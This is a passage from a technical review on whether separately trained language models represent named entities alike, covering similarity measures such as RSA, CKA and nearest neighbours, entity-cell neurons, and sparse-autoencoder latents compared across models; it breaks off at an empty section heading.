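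Reasoning before answering let GPT-5 and the Gemini models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. This may be because writing out what the model does recall about a person recreates some of the text in which the missing fact appeared during training.

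## Do different models arrange the same entities in the same pattern?

Entities that appear often in training text tend to have better representations in both OLMo-7B and GPT-J, but the two models' representations of the Beatles could still have little in common. Comparing the representations number by number can't show whether they are similar. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each token and GPT-2 has 768, so most of Llama's numbers have no counterpart. Models of equal width have the same problem, because each starts training from its own random weights, so the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in another. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as a lack of natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Shuffling the 4,096 positions in Llama's residual stream and rearranging the weights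 to match would produce a model that generates exactly the same text, yet a number-by-number comparison with the original would find almost no resemblance.

Researchers therefore compare how each model arranges many items relative to one another. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, trace this idea to Shepard and Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but need not be square. Similarly, if Paris is closer to Brussels than to Tokyo in both Llama and Mistral, the models agree on that point, even if the numbers differ.

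### Three measures of similarity

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** gives both models the same items, measures the distance between every pair of items within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA}(A,B)=\rho\big(\{d^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\;\{d^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Here $d^A_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in model $A$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks of the distances. The score is 1 if both models rank all pairs in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

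**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** became a standard measure for neural networks after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let $X$ be a table with one row of activity per item in the first model and $Y$ the same for the second, after subtracting each column's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. One can get the same number by calculating the inner product of every pair of items within each model and comparing the two resulting tables. An inner product is large if both items differ from the average in the same direction. CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's space or scaling all of it equally leaves the score unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

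**Mutual nearest neighbours** ignores most of the distances. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model $A$, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) chose this measure because CKA also depends on the similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Exactly how similar such items are may not matter for their purposes.

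### Three people and three cities

A high score on any of these measures can hide complete disagreement about individuals. Suppose two models place three people and three cities at these invented distances:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama – Michelle Obama | 2 | 4 |
| Michelle Obama – Michael Jordan | 3 | 3 |
| Barack Obama – Michael Jordan | 4 | 2 |
| Paris – Brussels | 2 | 4 |
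| Brussels – Tokyo | 3 | 3 |
| Paris – Tokyo | 4 | 2 |
| Any person – any city (9 pairs) | 10 | 10 |

Both models represent people far from cities, but within each category the two models' orders are exactly opposite. For example, Barack Obama is closest to Michelle Obama in Model A and to Michael Jordan in Model B.

To calculate RSA, replace the distances with ranks, averaging the ranks of ties. Distances of 2, 3 and 4 get ranks of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and the nine distances of 10 each get 11. The average rank is 8, so

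$$\rho=\frac{\sum (r^A-8)(r^B-8)}{\sum (r^A-8)^2}=\frac{186.5}{218.5}\approx 0.85.$$

Linear CKA is higher, at 0.99. The neighbour score depends on $k$. It is 1 with $k=2$, because each item's two nearest neighbours in both models are the other two members of its category, but 0 with $k=1$, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

The usual check is to shuffle the labels in one model many times and see what scores arise by chance. Shuffling all six labels gives an average RSA of 0, well below the two models' actual score of 0.85. But shuffling people only with people and cities only with cities gives an average of 0.93, so the actual score is lower than random assignment within each category produces on average.

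Researchers must therefore compare entities within a category to find out whether models agree about individuals. For the three people alone, RSA is −1 and CKA is 0.32. Random labels for three points at these distances would give an average CKA of 0.66, so 0.32 is not evidence of partial agreement.

The same problem occurs within every category. Two models might agree about people only in that both separate politicians from athletes, and about athletes only in that both separate cricketers from basketball players. A test of whether models agree about Steve and Mark Waugh would have to compare the brothers with other Australian batsmen of the 1990s.

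### Five models and 100,000 mentions

Sakata and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about entities. They ran RSA on the five models from their clustering study, using 100,000 randomly chosen mentions. From each model they took the layer that had best separated entities, which was layer 6 in GPT-2, layer 9 in Llama-2 13B and layer 8 in the other three. They compressed the activity to 20 dimensions, measured the straight-line distance between every pair of mentions, and correlated these distances across models.

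Pairs of language models were more alike than pairs that included static word vectors, which ignore context. The Llama-2 models, Llama-3 and Mistral resembled each other more than any of them resembled GPT-2. Sakata and colleagues take this as a sign that larger and more capable models converge on similar structures for entities.

One outlier is weak evidence for that conclusion. GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models, but it is also older and has a different design. Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B all have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and Meta made all the Llama models. Any of these similarities could explain why GPT-2 differs from the rest. Separating capability from the other explanations would require testing many more models.

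The compression could also inflate the scores, because it uses the same entity labels in every model. If two models represent grammar or writing style very differently, the compression would discard much of that difference, so their compressed activity could be far more alike than their full activity. However, the labels specify only which mentions belong to the same entity, so they would not place Paris near Brussels in both models. The static word vectors also went through the compression and were still less similar. The compression therefore probably raises the scores without creating the agreement. A good check would be to fit it on half of the entities and compare the models on the rest.

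Comparing mentions instead of entities may raise the score because of shared context. All the models read the same sentences, so if two names both come from football reports, their activity may be similar in every model because of the surrounding words. Entities with many mentions also count for more. Averaging all of an entity's mentions before comparing models would reduce both problems. Pairs of mentions of the same entity, such as two mentions of Obama, are a smaller concern, even if they are close together in every model. The data contain 7,877 entities, and if each had the same number of mentions, only about one pair in 8,000 would share an entity, which is too few to have much influence on a correlation over five billion pairs.

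The comparison also mixes all kinds of entities, so many of the pairs, like Obama and Paris, contain entities of different types. The result is fairly good evidence that these models share a large-scale layout of people, places and organisations, but weak evidence that they agree about individual entities, because a shared layout alone could produce high scores, as in the example with six entities.

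Cities allow a narrower test because each one is a unique object with a known location. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained seven models, each on a different geometric task about cities. In all but one, a linear probe eventually recovered the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. Those six models therefore came to represent much of the same information about individual cities, despite being trained on different tasks. A successful probe doesn't show that the distances between the cities' representations match across models, since two models can both encode coordinates and differ in everything else they represent about cities. Training on geometric tasks also favors representing location much more than training on ordinary text does.

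### Names compared with common nouns

If repetition across many instances helps models agree, they should agree more about dogs in general than about any particular dog. *Novel Aficionados and Doppelgängers* (2021) tested something close to this with older methods that represent a word by the words that appear near it. It built separate vector spaces from different parts of the same novel and compared them by RSA. The spaces were more similar for common nouns than for proper names. The methods also matched common nouns across parts better than they matched characters' names. This pattern held across the methods tested.

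The result fits the idea that unique objects are a hard case. However, part of a novel is a tiny amount of text compared with what a language model is trained on, and characters, unlike the meaning of "table", change over a story. Modern models are trained on a vast number of documents about the Eiffel Tower, so the disadvantage of names may be much smaller for famous entities.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

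Sakata and colleagues connect their result to a broader claim by Huh and colleagues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues argue that images and texts are different projections of the same world, so models that learn enough from either will end up with similar representations. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

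They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also describe a specific pattern on which models could converge. For two observations $a$ and $b$, let

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together. If the Eiffel Tower and Paris occurred together 100 times as often as chance would predict, $K$ would be $\log 100\approx4.6$. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, training a model to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't leads to vectors whose inner products equal $K$ plus a constant. Any two such models would then have the same inner products, and therefore the same CKA-style geometry.

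This goes further than the natural latent theorems, which guarantee shared information but nothing about distances. It also needs stronger assumptions, including that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower clearly doesn't. Huh and colleagues suggest that where observations lose information, the information they share limits how similar the representations can become. In support, they found that language and vision models agreed more on images with longer, more detailed captions. A similar limit should apply to how two models represent an obscure painter if they were trained on different newspaper articles about the painter.

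In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. The score would be about 0.01 by chance, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 should count as strong. Vision models that performed well on many tasks were also more like each other than weak ones were.

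### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence between models comes from how similarity is measured. Larger models usually have wider residual streams and more layers, and either can raise the similarity score even when two models have nothing in common.

Width matters because random vectors with many numbers are almost perpendicular to each other. In each model, every item then appears similar only to itself. CKA counts this as agreement between the models. For two sets of unrelated random vectors with $n$ items and $d$ numbers per vector, CKA comes out at roughly

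$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items and 8,192 numbers per item, the chance level is 0.89. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level is only $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on the width of the model.

When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models give more chances of a high score by luck. Two models with 32 layers each allow 1,024 comparisons.

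To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, repeated the whole analysis many times, and found the score $\tau$ that chance rarely exceeds. They then rescaled the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.90 falls to 0.09 if $\tau$ is 0.89. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. CKA rose with the quality of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and they found no systematic increase with model size after the correction. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation with language model quality stayed near 0.85.

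Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. Even among close neighbours, the distances differed between models. If this also holds for entities, two models might both have Brussels among the nearest neighbours of Paris but at different distances, and they might differ in where they place Michael Jordan relative to either city. However, the tests compared language models with image or video models, so the result may not hold between two language models, which have more in common.

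Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such results can differ because the measures set different standards of agreement. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree by a very strict standard, but the main evidence for it is shared neighbours, which is one of the weakest standards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence in general "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what models converge to.

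Sakata and colleagues' comparison largely avoids both biases. It used 20 numbers per mention and 100,000 mentions, so the width effect is negligible, and it chose each layer by how well it separated entities, not by how well it matched another model. But shuffling all the mentions would not fix the problem with categories. It would remove the agreement between models about people and places, so any such agreement would count as better than chance. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need a restricted shuffle, which for entities means swapping people only with people and cities only with cities.

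*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to argue that even a well-corrected score can't establish what an internal state represents. If a horse in bad light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone can't explain why the state represents dogs and not "dogs or badly lit horses". Comparing the state with a similar one in another model doesn't help, because the second model may react to the horse in the same way.

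### First names in 17 models

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, compared many more models than Sakata and colleagues did, but used first names instead of entities. Their 17 models came from seven families: Aya, Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo, Phi and Qwen. They used linear CKA to compare the lookup-table vectors of 7,460 names that are a single token in every model.

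| Models compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Average within a family | 0.694 |
| Average between families | 0.544 |
| Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B | 0.899 |
| Aya 8B and Aya 32B | 0.865 |
| Llama 8B and OLMo 32B | 0.667 |

Models from the same family were more alike, often despite large differences in size. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that shared lineage, tokenizers, architecture or training data could explain this. They repeated the comparison separately for names associated with each gender and with each of several racial and ethnic groups. In every group, average similarity was 0.102 to 0.133 higher within families than between them, so the difference doesn't depend on mixing the groups.

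The score of 0.544 needs more caution because part of it could come from chance. With 7,460 names, the formula for chance similarity gives about 0.35 for random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. The figure is lower for real vectors, which vary more in some directions than in others. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between 0.694 and 0.544, because the same 17 models contribute to both averages.

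A first name also doesn't identify a specific entity. The lookup table has one vector for "Michael", whether the next word is "Jordan" or an unknown person's surname, so the vector contains nothing specific to either man. The similarity between models could reflect which names are usually French, or male, or common among people born in the 1950s. These results show that separately trained models organise names in partly similar ways before processing any context, but the models could still represent the people with those names completely differently.

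### Models with different languages and designs

Similarity can also be much lower when models are trained on different texts. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters, each developed by a different group for a single language. CKA between the last layers of the English model and the Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian models was only 0.13 to 0.22 on translations of the same sentences. In a separate family of small models, similarity rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for first names, because they come from whole sentences and from the opposite end of the network.

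*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) used a stricter test than matching distances. It tried to fit the activity of five models from four organisations into one common space only by rotating it. At the final layer, vectors from one model retrieved their counterparts in another with 0.91 to 0.93 accuracy. The method also worked on ordinary English with unfamiliar grammar, but not on mathematical or logical notation.

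The common space did not work in the middle layers. It worked at the final layer, but this is weak evidence about entities because the final layers mostly encode the next word. Sakata and colleagues found entity information easiest to read much earlier, at around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. Two models could therefore be very similar at the output and still represent Paris quite differently in earlier layers. An apparent agreement between models at the level of categories also disappeared once the researchers added controls.

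### Why untrained models can look more alike

A correction for chance assumes that two unrelated models would give unrelated responses to the same items. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that even models with random weights don't behave this way. They compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and then repeated the comparison with untrained versions:

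| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (5 neighbours) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

With 800 problems, the chance level for shared neighbours is below 0.01, so chance can't explain an overlap of 0.592. Usama and Chang attribute the overlap to features that all transformers share, such as the running sum in the residual stream. A network with random weights still preserves a lot of information about its input, and two problems that share many words will probably produce similar activity in any such network. Shuffling the problems would not correct for this, because the similarity depends on matching each problem with itself across networks.

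The same thing could happen with names. "Steve Waugh" and "Mark Waugh" end in the same word, so untrained models would probably place them close together despite having learned nothing about cricket. A convincing comparison of entities should therefore include untrained models run on the same sentences. Static word vectors are a useful baseline, but they don't show what a transformer does before training.

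Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. The scores alone don't establish this. The total could also have fallen from 0.864 to 0.612 because training replaced similarity based on wording with a smaller amount based on meaning. Testing names that look different but refer to the same city, such as "Rangoon" and "Yangon", could distinguish these explanations. Nothing in an untrained model would place such names together, so if trained models do, the agreement must come from learning.

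Agreement also varied greatly between layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as models encoding their input in similar ways but diverging as they produce an answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that a common space worked only at the final layer. But the studies used different inputs and tests, and CKA can be high even when no rotation matches individual items well. It would be risky to assume from either study that models agree most at the layers carrying entity representations.

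### Famous and obscure entities

The natural abstraction account predicts that models should agree more about the Eiffel Tower than about a minor footballer, because many independent texts cover the tower. No published study seems to have tested this by checking whether the similarity between models varies with the popularity of the entities.

Two studies come close to answering this question. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) compared the representations of frequent and rare first names, using CKA among other measures, but only within each model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata and measured what models know about each group. For DeepSeek V3.2, recall rose from 0.354 for the least popular entities to 0.472 for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed at about 0.09 in every group. So popularity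 affects some models' knowledge more than others', and one model may know a popular entity well while another doesn't.

Models could also represent obscure entities similarly because they have learned so little about them. On the reasoning problems, Usama and Chang found more similarity on problems that most models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830). They link this to more diffuse attention on hard problems, which makes the models' activity less distinctive. Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on the easier problems. Two models that have learned nothing about a footballer might likewise have similar activity at his name, because both represent only its spelling and the fact that it is a name. As they learned about him, their representations could at first become less alike.

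A useful test would take several hundred people with the same occupation and nationality, average each model's representations of each person's mentions, and compare each person's nearest neighbours between models. Researchers could then group the people by how many independent texts in the training data discuss them, and subtract the similarity that untrained models show on the same sentences. They would also need to check that both models can answer questions about each person. If agreement still rose with the number of texts, it would be much better evidence for shared representations of individuals than any existing score.

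## Do different models use the same internal parts for the same entity?

Two models may arrange entities in the same pattern but use different parts to represent them. For example, one model might represent Paris with a single neuron and the other with thousands. Researchers therefore also compare the parts, mainly MLP neurons and SAE latents.

### Searching for entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for *entity cells*, MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across different prompts, such as the neuron they reversed to suppress facts about Barack Obama. They searched seven models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 200 popular entities from the question dataset PopQA: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly films and series.

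For each entity, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they also measured each neuron's average activity $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 399 general prompts. They then rescaled its activity $a$ to $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$ and calculated a stability score over the prompts about the entity:

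$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on the prompts about Trump with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6. Their scores are 100 and 24, so the steadier neuron ranks higher even though the other responds more strongly.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. Yona and colleagues take the concentration in early layers as a sign that the model identifies entities early, which would fit subject enrichment. But part of the concentration may come from how the score works. Early layers have mixed in little of the surrounding text, so activity at "Trump" changes less from prompt to prompt there, which raises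 the score.

The score is also based on only two prompts per entity, so chance can inflate it. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores over 1,000 because its standard deviation is so small, far above the score of the steady neuron in the example. Among about 530,000 neurons, a few will have values this close by accident. The search also returns a top neuron for every entity, whether or not the model has anything like an entity cell, so the evidence for such cells has to come from interventions.

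### Suppressing and activating a cell

The first intervention multiplies the cell's activity by a factor that goes from 1 down to −3. A cell passes if this substantially damages the model's recall of facts about the cell's entity without causing a general breakdown. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 cells passed, including 56 of the 82 for places but only 26 of the 48 for people. The cells for George Washington, Muhammad Ali and California failed, so even a very famous entity may not have a cell that passes.

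The second intervention tests whether a cell can bring back knowledge when the name is missing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at "X" to an average over many entities. They then changed one neuron, moving it from its average value $m$ towards its value $v$ for Obama:

$$a \leftarrow m+\alpha\,(v-m)$$

An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Given the real names, the model correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. The entity's own cell restored the correct answer on 63.3% of those 109 questions, while another entity's cell did so on 1.8%, no better than the average state alone. A single neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, and adding more raised this only to 42.

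Yona and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best result, so the 63.3% is optimistic, as they acknowledge. The highest values also push the neuron far outside its normal range. But nine attempts would rarely produce the name of Obama's wife from a neuron unrelated to him, so the gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is good evidence that the cells carry information about particular entities. The evidence covers only popular entities and two questions about each. They also scored only the first token, which can count a lucky association as knowledge.

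They also repeated the search with variants of the names. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. These variants end in different tokens, so the neurons can't just be detecting one string of letters.

### The neuron for Troy

Yona and colleagues published the top cell for all 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B. In four pairs, one name ends with the whole of the other:

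| Names | Top cells | Which passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Troy; Helen of Troy | same neuron in layer 2 | Troy only |
| Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | same neuron in layer 2 | both |
| Japan; Empire of Japan | same neuron in layer 1 | both |
| Mexico; New Mexico | different neurons, in layers 1 and 4 | New Mexico only |

No other entities in the map share a cell. If the top cells were scattered at random over the roughly 114,000 neurons in the first six layers, we would expect about 0.2 shared pairs among 200 entities. The map has three, all with the same last word, which is clearly not a coincidence. Yona and colleagues don't discuss these pairs, so the interpretation that follows is an inference from their map.

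Helen of Troy is the clearest evidence against the idea that each neuron represents the entity named by the whole phrase. The neuron that responds most steadily to her name is the one for the city, and reversing it doesn't damage the model's recall of facts about her enough to pass the test. The model must be using other parts for those facts. The search measures activity at the word "Troy", which is probably why it found the city's neuron.

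Atlético de Madrid is harder to interpret because reversing the Madrid neuron damages recall about both the city and the football club. Facts about the club may depend partly on the city, as its location does, but the neuron still isn't literally "entity-specific". The detailed Obama test used Donald Trump as the comparison, and a similarly unrelated comparison for Madrid would not reveal that its neuron also affects recall about the club. The Japanese pair is weaker evidence either way, since the Empire of Japan is an earlier state of the same country.

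New Mexico doesn't share Mexico's neuron, but it probably would if the neurons responded only to the last word of a name. The results for "FBI" and for "Paris" in other scripts are also evidence against that explanation.

A reasonable middle view is that many of these cells represent whatever the last part of the name usually refers to, in any spelling or language, and that a longer name only sometimes has its own cell. Two people with the same surname, such as Steve and Mark Waugh, would be a good test of this, but the 200 entities include no such pair.

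### Grandmother cells

Yona and colleagues compare entity cells to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person, such as your grandmother, however you encounter her. In 2005, neuroscientists recording from epilepsy patients reported a neuron that responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost none of the other pictures they showed. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried argued in 2008 that such neurons are sparse, meaning that each responds to few things, but are not grandmother cells. Electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons, and an experiment can show only a limited number of pictures, so finding an Aniston neuron would be extraordinarily unlikely unless many neurons responded to her and each also responded to other things that nobody tested. In a language model, researchers can record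 every neuron and try as many names as they like, so they could check directly whether a neuron responds to only one entity. The search for entity cells finds the best neuron for each entity but doesn't list everything else to which that neuron responds. Madrid and its football club share a cell, which suggests that these neurons often respond to more than one thing.

### The same search in other models

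Further training on conversations barely changes the cells. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat version of the same model, had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. This doesn't show that separately trained models agree, because the chat model began with the base model's weights.

Qwen3-8B is a better comparison, since it is a newer model from the same company. Its candidate cells were also concentrated in early layers, but the interventions worked less well. Neuron numbers can't be compared across models, but layers can. Obama's cell was in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B but layer 0 of Qwen3-8B, while Tokyo's was in layers 1 and 3, respectively, and Beijing's in layers 2 and 4. The suppression test for Obama was noisy in Qwen3-8B, so Yona and colleagues also showed the result for London, which was cleaner.

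Results were weaker again in models from other developers:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of these, cells that restored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

The last column counts entities for which activating up to five cells raised the probability of the right answer clearly above the controls and to at least 30% of its level with the real name. In the four non-Qwen models, altered spellings, acronyms and translations led to the same top cell only 30–50% of the time. These models' candidate cells were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper.

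Few of OLMo's cells pass, but those that do restore knowledge about as often as Qwen's. Reversing OLMo's Obama cell also damaged recall of facts about the comparison entity, so that cell is less selective.

Llama and Mistral can still answer questions about Obama. The search looks for one dominant neuron, so if a model divides an entity among twenty neurons, each may look unimportant. The failed searches are therefore evidence that these models use different parts, not that they lack a representation of Obama. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data might explain why Qwen is different, but the models also differ in design and other aspects of training, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

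### SAE latents differ even within one model

If many models distribute an entity over several neurons, SAE latents might be better units to compare. But two SAEs can learn different latents even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

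One study compared two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by pairing their latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity. It did this once with the directions that activate the latents and once with the directions the latents write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

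Adding more SAEs to the comparison reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the most similar latent in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. So an SAE may lack a latent for a meaningful pattern simply because of its random starting point.

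Paulo and Belrose didn't test latents for named entities separately. The least frequently active latents were the least likely to have matches, and most entities are rarely mentioned, so entity latents are probably among the less stable ones. Frequency is only a rough guide, because some unmatched latents were active more often than latents found in every SAE.

These results provide a baseline for comparisons between models. If two SAEs for a single model share 30% of their latents, a 30% overlap between SAEs for two different models would not be evidence that the models themselves differ.

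Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about SAEs. They assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of features, with only a few active at a time, and prove that under certain conditions an SAE recovers the most common features first. A larger SAE should keep these features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents.

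This conflicts less directly with the 30% in Llama than it may seem to, because Peng and colleagues varied the SAE's size and training text as well as its starting weights, and studied a different kind of model. Their most stable latents were for common features, while a dictionary of 131,000 latents contains many for rare features. Both studies give the least reason to expect stability in these rare latents, which would include one for a minor footballer.

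### Comparing latents across models

Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 latents that matched between their two embedding models with a correlation of at least 0.7, or about 8% of each 131,072-latent dictionary. With a threshold of 0.5, they found 27,000, or about 21%. Their examples of matches include latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch species, which are kinds of things rather than individual entities. One dictionary has a latent for the saxophonist John Coltrane, beneath broader latents for jazz and music, so a large enough SAE can single out one person. They also tested how well the SAEs recovered places at several levels of geography, and the largest dictionaries did best. But they averaged this result over the two models, so it doesn't show whether the models had latents for the same places.

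Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether corresponding latents have the same arrangement in both models, even if the individual latents differ. They paired latents that tended to be active on the same tokens, then discarded pairs that didn't share a top token or that responded mainly to punctuation and the like. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They compared the directions of the remaining latents using RSA and SVCCA, a measure that finds directions in each space along which the paired latents line up and averages the resulting correlations.

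The SVCCA similarity between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA similarity was only 0.195. SVCCA allows one space to be stretched to fit the other and RSA doesn't, so the models' latents matched much better after stretching than before.

The closest test of entities here uses a group of latents for countries. Lan and colleagues shuffled these latents only among themselves, so agreement about the category alone can't explain a score above the shuffled baseline. Between two Pythia models, the 32 country latents scored 0.72, compared with 0.14 after shuffling. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 country latents scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

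The Pythia result is decent evidence that two models can arrange particular countries similarly, and the Gemma result is too small to be evidence against this. However, both tests include only latents that already had a good partner. A "country" latent also needs only to respond strongly to country words, so it may cover several countries. Lan and colleagues report scores for groups, not for individual countries.

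### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary for several models instead of matching separate SAEs afterwards. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own map into and out of the dictionary, but a given latent, such as number 8319, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. During training, the active latents sometimes depend on all four models together and sometimes on just one, so that the dictionary also works for a single model.

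The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activity as separate SAEs did. For the same piece of text, about 59 of each model's 128 most active latents were common to all four models. Labels written separately from each model's strongest activations described the same concept for 88 of 90 latents.

The training procedure explains part of this agreement, since it rewards latents that let one model's activity reconstruct another's. The result shows that a common dictionary is possible, but four separate SAEs might not have found it. A latent's effects also differ between models. Ognev and colleagues amplified the same latent in two models and listed the 30 tokens that each model favoured most as a result. The typical overlap between the lists was 0.19. Mismatched latents had no overlap, so 0.19 reflects real agreement, which Ognev and colleagues describe as partial.

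They don't report a separate test of entities. The rare shared latents they print mostly detect words, such as "free" and "bar". Two respond to "United", which appears in the names of the United States, the United Kingdom and Manchester United. This is unsurprising because each model used only about 24,500 latents. If the frequency cutoff for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries applies here, few things mentioned less than once in about 25,000 tokens would have a latent, which would exclude almost every named person.

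Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected several models to a common space and then trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it. For the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, an overlap of about 0.6. One of the latents they show responds to "Pakistani", "Swedish" and "Egyptian". Models that share this latent have a common representation of nationality as a category, but the latent doesn't distinguish Pakistan from Sweden.

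### Moving a state from one model to another

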